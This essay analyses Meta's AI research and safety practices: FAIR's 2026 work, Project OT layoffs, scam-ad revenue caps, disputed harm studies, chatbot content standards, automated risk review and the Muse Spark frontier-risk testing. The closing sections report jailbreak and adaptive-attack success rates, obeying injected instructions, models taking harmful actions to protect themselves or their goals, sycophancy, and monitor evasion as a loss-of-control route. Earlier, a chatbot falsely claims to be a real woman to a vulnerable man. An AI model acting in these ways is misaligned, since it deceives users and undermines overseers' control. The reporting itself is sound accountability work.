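Most researchers could not do the same. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and investors are betting that world models could eventually be worth a fortune to robot makers. They have no such reason to fund someone who checks whether a ranking system treats Black and white users alike. AMI Labs does present its future systems as controllable and safe, in line with LeCun's earlier proposals for built-in guardrails, so some of its money may pay for safety-relevant research.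 But that research would address the systems AMI Labs hopes to build, and it will not reduce the risks of the models Meta releases in the meantime.

### FAIR in 2026

FAIR still exists and publishes. In October 2026 it held a two-day summit on open science at Meta's headquarters, where it presented new work with universities and hospitals. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes the results but does not name the lab's current head. Rob Fergus led the lab when Wang reorganised MSL in August 2025.

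One release was UMA Nitro, a faster version of the Universal Model for Atoms. Chemists simulate a substance by calculating the force on each atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating this many times. Exact calculations are slow, so the model is trained to predict the forces. FAIR's models have also been used to study the crystal forms of drugs, which affect how a pill dissolves. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Riverside, they identified many of the forms that drug molecules can take, without additional training data.

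FAIR also presented ATLAS, an open library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The library covers 26 textbooks and contains more than 45,000 checked definitions and results. A third project pays researchers to collect brain data from patients, anonymise it and share it openly. Meta raised the project's target from 15,000 to 25,000 hours of data.

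ATLAS comes closest to safety research. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a mathematician does not need to trust the system, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. She still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one she meant, and Meta says mathematicians do this. Some safety researchers hope to apply the same method to software, so that a program written by an AI would come with a proof that it never does certain harmful things. But Meta presents ATLAS only as a tool for mathematicians, and nothing else it reported from the summit concerns AI safety.

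### Project OT

Between LeCun's departure and the summit, Meta made a much larger round of cuts. In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior managers planned a reorganisation called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarises it in detail. Managers considered scenarios that would have shrunk some teams by as much as 60%. The plan included layoffs in May and again in November.

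Zuckerberg called off the plans for November hours before the first round. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta went ahead with that round on 20 May, cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. Meta acknowledged the project but said it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company and that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs.

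Through Project OT, Meta applied Wang's argument for small teams to much of the company. It replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title of "builder". By June, at least 11 units had adopted this structure, including some research teams. Pods this small have little room for someone who only checks the others' work.

The early results were poor. Changes to code on Meta's internal platforms rose by 220% in a year, but the number of changes that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and staff spent 70% more time resolving them. These figures are what one would expect if people produced code faster than anyone could check it, but they do not prove that small teams or AI agents caused the incidents, since Meta was changing many things at once.

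It is unclear whether the May layoffs affected FAIR, although the summit shows that the lab survived. Meta declined to say which units had faced the most drastic scenarios, but said that several major ones were exempt. Meta was trying to catch up in AI and so had reasons to spare its AI researchers, but it had laid some off seven months earlier while hiring others.

Project OT gives a clearer picture of Meta's finances. The company had just reported a quarterly net income of $26.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites a March Reuters report that the layoffs were partly meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure. Meta planned to spend at least $130 billion on that infrastructure in 2026, which analysts expected to use up the cash from its operations. Advertising still brought in plenty of money, but Meta now had to weigh spending on staff in every part of the company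 against spending on data centres.

### Wound down or put to use?

Buntz writes that Meta is scaling FAIR back significantly while it puts more into product-focused teams. This is one of two common readings of what happened to the lab, and the October layoffs, the extra review of papers and the loss of LeCun all support it. Former employees had predicted the cutback in April 2025, when LeCun still denied that the lab was dying.

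The other reading is that Meta kept FAIR and gave it a purpose. Wang said as much in his August memo, and the argument for it is decent. A researcher who improves a model used by hundreds of millions of people may do more good than one who publishes a paper few people read. Meta had also fallen behind despite FAIR's freedom, so a new manager could reasonably want something different.

The lab's work in 2026 fits neither account very well. It was expanding a project on brain data and persuading a college chemistry course to adopt its software, which a lab that Meta was winding down would hardly do. It was also showing off drug crystals and mathematics textbooks, which it would not do if it existed to supply TBD Lab. Evidence of a large contribution by FAIR to Meta's main models would be in Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, released in April 2026. Japan Today's *Meta releases first new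 AI model since shaking up team* (2026) reports that Meta credited the whole division with rebuilding its AI systems "from the ground up", which does not show how much came from FAIR.

FAIR most likely became smaller and lost most of its influence over Meta's AI strategy, but kept some freedom to do open science in fields where Meta has no product to protect. This work costs Meta little by its standards and earns it goodwill among scientists. FAIR's survival in this form is compatible with everything Wang and Zuckerberg wanted. It also suggests that an advertising company will still pay for curiosity-driven research, as long as the research doesn't interfere with work on its main models.

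### Safety research and basic research

The October layoffs are weak evidence about Meta's attitude to safety research. Little of FAIR's work had concerned safety, so even a deep cut there might have removed only a few safety researchers. The product teams, which built safeguards for chatbots, may have lost more people who worked on safety. Without a breakdown of the 600 jobs by subject, outsiders cannot tell how many involved safety.

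They reveal even less about research on ranking and ads. Meta had moved its teams for ads and recommendations into product engineering in 2022, three years before it founded MSL. Wang therefore had few such researchers to dismiss. (Meta did cut risk-review staff elsewhere in the company that same month.)

Still, Wang's reason for the cuts, that he wanted fewer conversations before each decision, should worry anyone who cares about safety. When a safety researcher asks a product team to wait for another test, that is also a conversation, and to the product manager it looks much like the others. Many of these conversations do waste time, and a lab that holds too many will fall behind, but a company that wants to remove delays has to deliberately keep the useful ones. The published parts of Wang's memo contain no such exception.

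FAIR's new task could help or harm safety-relevant research, depending on what TBD Lab wants. FAIR's image watermarking method had to be built into the generator to work, and closer ties to the people who train Meta's models would make a similar method easier to install. But the researchers who built the watermark did not have to wait for a product team to ask for it. If FAIR's staff must now show that an idea will improve the next model, they will find it easier to justify work on reasoning or speed than on a harm users have not yet noticed.

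When Meta cuts basic research, other funders can often support it, but research on Meta's own products may stop. LeCun could take his work on world models to Paris, and Rives could continue his protein research elsewhere, because neither subject depends on Meta. A researcher who studies how Facebook's feed affects its users cannot easily continue elsewhere, because Meta has the data and controls the system. Outsiders can do some of this work. Researchers tested the Variance Reduction System by buying pairs of housing ads and measuring who saw them, but only Meta could change how it delivered the ads.

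## Where safety work met revenue and product goals

Meta published little of its reasoning for splitting up RAI and shrinking FAIR, so outsiders have had to infer its motives. Leaked documents, court filings and testimony provide more evidence about four other subjects: scam advertising, research on harm to users, rules for chatbots, and the review of new products for risk. For scam ads, managers wrote down how much revenue they were prepared to lose.

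### Scam advertising

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published figures on fraud from internal Meta documents. In late 2024, staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. They estimated that people saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and others from the prize-winning series.

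Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to plan its spending on fighting fraud, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

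Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. By the calculation RAI's researchers used for bullying filters, this cutoff means Meta acted as if banning one honest advertiser were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business (0.95/0.05 = 19).

That somewhat overstates Meta's leniency, because suspects below the cutoff had to pay more to win an ad auction. Suppose Meta counts a suspect's bid at half its value. If he offers $4, he competes as if he had offered $2 and loses to a shop that offers $3. To win, he has to offer more than $6, and Meta may then earn more from him than it would have from the shop. Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so Meta did accept some loss.

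### The cap on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. It covered lost revenue both from scam ads and from harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake.

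Suppose the team has a list of suspects who will spend $400 million in those six months, and that 80% of the money comes from fraudsters. Blocking everyone on the list would cost almost three times the limit. The team can block only about a third of the spending, which stops $108 million of fraud and $27 million of honest advertising but lets the other $212 million of fraud continue.

Better research would help little. If a new detector produced a list that was 95% fraud, blocking the same $135 million would stop $128 million of fraud, only $20 million more than with the original list. Meta's limit protected revenue from fraud as well as from honest ads. A limit meant to protect honest businesses would count only the honest ads, and would have let the team block the whole original list, which contained just $80 million of honest advertising.

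Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's note suggests staff treated it as one, but it is unclear how they counted the losses. When Meta blocks an ad, another advertiser's ad can take its place. If replacement ads recovered 80% of the money, blocking the whole $400 million list would cost $80 million and fit within the limit.

Meta's targets offer some support for this more generous reading. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. A team that could lose only 0.15% of revenue could hardly make the first cut, of 2.8 percentage points, if every blocked dollar counted in full against that limit. Even on this reading, the executives planned for banned ads to bring in more than a twentieth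 of Meta's revenue in 2027.

### The Chinese advertisers

Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham described a clearer case in December 2025. Meta earned $18.4 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and its staff calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams and other banned ads. Meta set up a team to address it, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" because of a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, the share of banned ads had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

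Unlike with RAI, figures are available from before, during and after the team's work. The closure may not have caused the whole rise, since fraudsters also change their methods. In May 2025, after the closure, staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly through protected agency partners. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those partners, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

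### Checking advertisers' identities

Meta could also have checked every advertiser's identity, which its staff knew would reduce fraud. They estimated it would cost about $2 billion to set up, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (about $7.9 billion on 2024 figures). Meta chose to do it only where the law required. Staff had planned to announce a worldwide programme in 2025, but leaders changed their minds.

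Under a Taiwanese law, regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profit in Taiwan. In Meta's tests, verification in markets with such laws reduced scam ads by up to 29%. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue.

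In Japan, Meta staff repeated the searches that regulators were likely to make in its public Ad Library and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone pointed out that the deleted ads also disappeared from Meta's apps, which is a benefit. However, if staff remove mainly the ads that regulators search for, the search results no longer fairly represent the rest of Meta's ads.

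Meta has since changed course on verification. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024, and IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Meta wants to raise that share to 90% by the end of 2026. The remaining 10% could still include a lot of fraud, because unverified advertisers cause a disproportionate share of it.

Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads on 22 October 2026, the first American state to do so. The Consumer Federation of America had filed a similar suit in April and Santa Clara County in May, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Rhode Island accuses Meta of helping to create and optimise the ads and of misleading people about its efforts against fraud. Meta called the case "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in a year, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta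 over scam ads*. The state still has to prove its allegations. Law professor Michael Yelnosky says in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* that a court must decide whether Meta did more than passively post other people's ads.

### Research on harm to users

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents included a survey in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Neither side could establish cause from the survey, because it recorded only what the girls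 believed about their own feelings.

Other documents showed staff had found that a 2018 change to the news feed's ranking, which rewarded comments and shares, also rewarded anger. According to an April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg did not want to apply a proposed fix widely if that would materially reduce the company's main measure of engagement. Facebook did use the fix for political and health posts. This supports Hao's claim that the company steered RAI away from engagement, since Zuckerberg was weighing the same trade-off himself.

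Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen, could have provided better evidence of whether Facebook harms its users. After a week without Facebook, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing by American school districts. The districts allege that Meta called off further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that one employee insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

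Stone gave a different account, quoted by LegalReader. He said Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that Meta stopped it because they could not. People who believe Facebook makes them unhappy may feel better after quitting simply because they expect to.

This is a difficulty because participants know they have quit Facebook, whereas patients in a drug trial do not know whether they have received the drug or a placebo. Randomly choosing who quits would not solve the problem. Researchers could reduce it by asking participants beforehand what they expect, by having another group quit a different app, or by measuring something less subjective, such as sleep. In a larger experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and other economists found a small improvement in well-being among randomly chosen users who stayed off Facebook for four weeks, so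 Mercury's result is at least plausible.

Stone's explanation would be a better reason to redesign the study than to stop it. A company that badly wanted the answer would probably have tried again. Still, the allegation that Meta buried the result comes from opponents in a lawsuit, who choose which documents to quote. Fast Company reports that they also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew. Meta denies the allegations.

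In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother. He said a manager then had the recording deleted. The researchers and other current and former employees said that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen and sometimes block sensitive research. Meta dismissed the claims as nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. It also said privacy law can require it to delete data about children.

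The researchers worked at Meta, which gives their testimony weight, but no court has tested it. If their account is accurate, Meta was more likely trying to limit its legal risk and protect a product it wanted to grow than to defend ad revenue, because Reality Labs earned almost nothing from ads.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

In an American lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial. A study that finds harm may help a company fix its product, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about the harm. This can make it cheaper for a company not to do the study.

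Suppose Meta thinks there is a 40% chance that a feature harms teenagers. Removing the feature would cost $300 million in revenue. If Meta keeps a harmful feature, plaintiffs will win $200 million on average, or $1 billion if they can prove that the company knew about the harm. Without a study, the expected cost is 40% of $200 million, or $80 million. With a study, Meta would remove the feature if harm were found, because that costs less than losing $1 billion in court. The expected cost is then 40% of $300 million, or $120 million, plus the price of the study. Meta therefore saves at least $40 million on average by not doing the study, even if the feature does far more damage than that to its users.

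The comparison reverses if courts punish wilful ignorance as heavily as knowledge. Skipping the study then costs 40% of $1 billion, or $400 million, so the study is well worth its price. Lawsuits can therefore encourage or discourage research, depending on how courts treat a company that avoided finding out. Companies that don't sell ads face the same choice, as makers of cigarettes and medicines did long before Facebook existed.

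Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was the first witness in the states' trial over teenagers and social media in August 2026. The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) reports his testimony that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. He said the company was very good at detecting fake accounts but had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected children. American privacy law gives a company extra duties when it knows that a user is under 13, so good age checks can create obligations that Meta would otherwise avoid, as well as remove users who see ads.

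### What courts have decided

The states settled during the second week of the trial, so the jury never decided whether Béjar was right. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery. Juries in other cases have found against Meta.

| Case | Subject | Stage | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico, first case | Misleading users about young people's safety | Jury verdict in March 2026, then a judge's order | $375 million plus $567 million |
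| KGM, Los Angeles | One plaintiff's claim of social media addiction | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in 2026 | $6 million |
| New Mexico, second case | Misleading users about privacy and harmful content | Jury verdict in September 2026; Meta plans to appeal | $25 billion |
| Most US states | Designing apps to addict children and misleading the public about the risks | Settlement announced in August 2026, subject to court approval | Up to about $18 billion |
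| School districts | Harm to young people, including the claims about Project Mercury | About 1,200 cases active in August 2026 | Undecided |

The second New Mexico case produced the clearest finding about what Meta knew. Jurors found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading and counted more than 43 million violations, according to Mint's *Meta Platforms ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico*. State law allows up to $5,000 for each violation. The judge said that more than $219 billion was warranted but reduced this to $25 billion. WSVN's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that he concluded the deception was intentional. A plaintiff usually needs internal evidence to prove intent, but it is not clear from a verdict which exhibits persuaded the jurors. Meta called the case an attempt to tax speech and expects to win on appeal.

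None of these verdicts establishes that Meta buried Project Mercury. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that a rural Kentucky school district's test case settled just before trial, so no jury ruled on the allegation there either.

The states' settlement could make it less advantageous for Meta not to look for harm. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an independent auditor who has wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The agreement also sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. Béjar praised the rules on age checks because they include goals and independent tests, but objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm.

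The settlement's limits directly reduce how much attention Meta can sell, but only for minors. Teenagers can turn off personalised recommendations, which remain on by default. The Center for Digital Democracy argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the deal leaves the underlying problem alone because Meta sells young people's attention. This fairly describes the incentive, although a time limit affects the business more directly than a ban on visible "like" counts does.

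### Rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Horwitz reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's rules for its chatbots. The rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, but gave other examples of permissible romantic talk with minors. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

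Staff and contractors used these rules when building and training Meta's generative AI products, so the rules affected what the chatbots learned. If a reply is acceptable under the guidelines, a contractor who follows them will approve it, and training on such judgements will teach the chatbot to produce similar replies. A filter such as Llama Guard offers little protection here, however good the research behind it, because it enforces whatever rules the developer gives it.

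Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Some of these people were responsible for catching such rules, so this case differs from the usual complaint about embedded ethics staff, which is that nobody consults them early enough or that a product manager overrules them. A central team might have objected, but the approval shows that giving specialists a formal role in a decision does not guarantee a good one.

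Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been there. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the rules that allowed romantic role-play with adults and false information. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey's office noted that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report. The office also referred to a letter Markey had sent about Meta's chatbots in September 2023.

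Later in August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. The court in New Mexico's youth safety case also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots.

There is some evidence that engagement influenced the rules. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Alison Lee, a researcher who left RAI shortly before its breakup, said companies keep people using their products by exploiting the wish to feel seen and affirmed. She linked this to how social media companies encourage use to sell more ads.

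Horwitz's main example was Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and later died. The rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings. Four months after his death, Reuters found that the chatbot was still suggesting romantic meetings. Meta declined to comment on the death.

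A desire for engagement could explain the romantic chatbots, since people return to a companion they feel attached to. It does not explain why anyone would approve false advice about cancer or a racist paragraph, since neither is an obvious way to attract users. The documents contain no estimate of the money Meta would lose by forbidding any of this. Chatbots brought in little advertising revenue at the time, although Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to target ads. The standards look like a product group's attempt to avoid refusing too many requests, combined with very poor judgement about children.

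### Automated risk review

Risk review is Meta's internal check of product changes for privacy, safety and legal risks. In May 2025, NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes such as a new sharing setting on Instagram before launch. In the new process, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met them.

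Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's argument has merit, because automating routine reviews could make users safer. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 changes a month and 900 are routine, such as a new button that collects no data. An automated system can apply the same rule to every button, while a tired reviewer may not. If each review takes two hours, automating the 900 saves 1,800 hours, enough for reviewers to spend 20 hours instead of two on each of the other 100 changes.

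That benefit depends on Meta recognising which cases are difficult and giving the saved hours to them. If 2% of the 900 "routine" changes carry a serious hidden risk, 18 a month will bypass the experts unless the system flags them. The system relies on information from the people who want to launch a change, and they may not realise that a setting that is harmless for adults reveals a child's location to strangers. Zvika Krieger, who led Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, warned NPR that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

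In October 2025, the same week it laid off 600 people in MSL, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to The New York Times. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that Meta had moved from individual manual reviews to more consistent, automated ones and needed fewer people in some roles. He said the new process gave more accurate and reliable results. Meta said it would maintain high compliance standards.

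The cuts weaken the argument that automation would free experts for harder work, since Meta used it at least partly to employ fewer people, but they do not show that the reviews became worse. Meta could test that fairly by sending a random sample of automatically approved changes to human experts and counting the serious risks they find. It has a strong legal reason to do so, because its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires it to review the privacy risks of new and changed products.

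### Revenue, liability and haste

The scam documents are direct evidence that advertising revenue limited safety work at Meta. Staff measured the fraud, found steps that reduced it, estimated what they would cost and often did less because of the cost. The research continued and was sometimes very good. Meta ran experiments on verification and hired consultants to investigate its Chinese business, but it was much less willing to pay for solutions than for research, so its research budget was a poor measure of its commitment.

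The 2020 memo about the news feed is also fairly direct evidence, although it concerns engagement and gives no revenue figure. The evidence from Project Mercury is weaker because advertising and the fear of lawsuits both gave Meta reasons to abandon the study, which also had a real methodological problem. Fear of lawsuits also fits the testimony about virtual reality, a business Meta was funding with its advertising profits.

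Meta showed poor judgement in its chatbot standards and was eager to make its products engaging, but nobody has produced a calculation like the one for scam ads. Automating risk review shows that Meta wants to move faster with fewer people. A software company with no advertisers could have made the same choice, and it might prove right if Meta checks the results honestly.

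## Meta's frontier risk rules and the testing of Muse Spark

Meta was late to take up research on frontier risk, even though such research poses little threat to its advertising. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. On 3 February 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Framework to carry them out (Meta, 2025).

### The 2025 framework

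The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each area, Meta listed three catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as people with little skill getting a known biological weapon. Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

For each outcome, Meta then identified the events that could cause it, which it calls threat scenarios, and the abilities a model would need to help bring them about. In one scenario, a small group gains enough scientific skill to carry out a complex biological procedure. A model could help if it had a specialist's knowledge and could explain it to laypeople. If tests found those abilities, Meta might run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.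 If 35% of the first group and 10% of the second completed a task, the uplift would be 25 percentage points.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that show when a developer must do more. Some companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, but Meta based its own on the outcomes a model would enable someone to bring about. It argued that abilities have good and bad uses and change faster than the outcomes worth preventing. The drawback is that Meta had to establish a whole chain of causes before its rules took effect. It also set no figure for "significant" uplift, because it thought the science was too immature, and left that judgement to senior managers.

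Meta revised its risk levels in April 2026:

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot prevent this. Stop development until it finds adequate safeguards. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot prevent this. Continue only if the risk is acceptable. |
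| High | The model gives significant help with a scenario. Do not release it; reduce the risk to moderate. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate (later "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release it. | The model could not substantially contribute. Release it. |

The phrase "uniquely enable" made the critical level of 2025 very hard to reach, because it meant that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies' models could each guide a novice through the same attack, neither would be critical. Meta could also lower a model's level by revising the framework. If a model did uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would look for other obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe, add any it found to the framework as new scenarios, and test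 the model again.

The framework did not cover the loss of human control over AI systems. LeCun, who still worked at Meta, had long argued that it was too early to study this problem, but there is no evidence that he influenced the document.

### The revision of April 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from MSL, and published a new version of its frontier risk rules. AFP (2026) reported that the model was at first available only in the United States. Meta called the new version of the rules "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

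Much of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more rigorous than the company's earlier rules. It replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard, so a model can count as dangerous even if a rival's model is equally dangerous. Meta also closed a related gap by requiring that the outcomes on its list be impossible without general-purpose AI. The earlier wording referred to "existing tools", which could have included other companies' chatbots. The definition of a frontier model is wider too. The old one covered models that exceeded, or in one passage matched, the most advanced in existence, so a company that had fallen behind could have argued that its models did not qualify. The new one also covers models that are more capable than Meta's own earlier ones in a dangerous area, or that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.

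The instruction at the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". This weakens the rule less than the wording suggests, because both versions let Meta continue only with adequate safeguards. However, the new framework drops the explicit promise to pause and refers instead to "acceptable levels" of risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, compared such policies and noted that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable. The rules on access are also vaguer. The old framework restricted a critical model to a small number of experts, while the new one calls for "heightened access controls".

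Loss of control is now one of the three risk areas. Meta concentrates on two safeguards that many loss-of-control scenarios would have to defeat, testing before release and monitoring during use, rather than trying to list every way an AI system might escape human direction. Testing could fail if AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can check for them, or if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitor or learns to evade it.

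### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The new framework requires approval from the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and also names a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him. Wang leads the group that trains Meta's largest models, so he has the final say on the safety of launches he stands to gain from. Legal, policy and risk staff take part in the review, and the board oversees compliance, but the framework gives no outsider a veto. Employees will be able to report breaches anonymously, but their reports will go to Wang and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance staff.

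Outsiders do get more information. Meta promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for its decision, though it may remove trade secrets. It also promises a "model spec" that describes how its models should behave, and says it will later test whether they do.

The full Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the release, so outsiders may not have seen all the evidence until people were already using the model. They also could not easily repeat the tests, because at launch Meta offered the model only in its own products, without the programming interface that researchers use to send a model thousands of questions.

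### Dangerous knowledge and hacking

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. Its most serious finding is that, without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the high risk level for chemical and biological weapons.

For part of the evidence, domain experts designed tasks around the obstacles a real attacker would face and wrote a scoring guide for each. Meta counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points. A version of Muse Spark without safety training reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about carrying out an attack. The best freely downloadable model, which Meta does not name, did so on 8, 9 and 12 respectively. Given such similar results, it would have been hard to argue under the 2025 standard that Muse Spark uniquely enabled anything.

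Meta's main published evidence for its safeguards is how often Meta AI, the chatbot built on Muse Spark, refuses dangerous requests. It refused 98% of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio. The framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable rate. When Meta disguised the prompts with five standard tricks, such as putting the request in a poem, Meta AI refused at least 92% with each trick. The framework's example of an acceptable rate for such attacks is only 40%, so a system could answer about 300 of the 501 prompts unsafely and still pass.

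These tricks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker changes tactics after each refusal. Meta plans to test such adaptive attacks on weapons questions. It has already tested them on a broader set of forbidden requests, without the chatbot's extra filters, and they succeeded 44.6% of the time. The high refusal rates are good evidence that Meta AI stops careless or impatient users, but weaker evidence that it stops determined ones.

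| Test result | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused dangerous biology prompts (Meta AI for Muse Spark) | 98.0% | 74.7% | 95.4% | 61.5% |
| Gave in to adaptive attacks | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in material it read | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Took a harmful action to protect itself or its goal | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.5% |
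| Gave a sycophantic answer | 62.9% | 47.6% | 51.9% | 65.6% |

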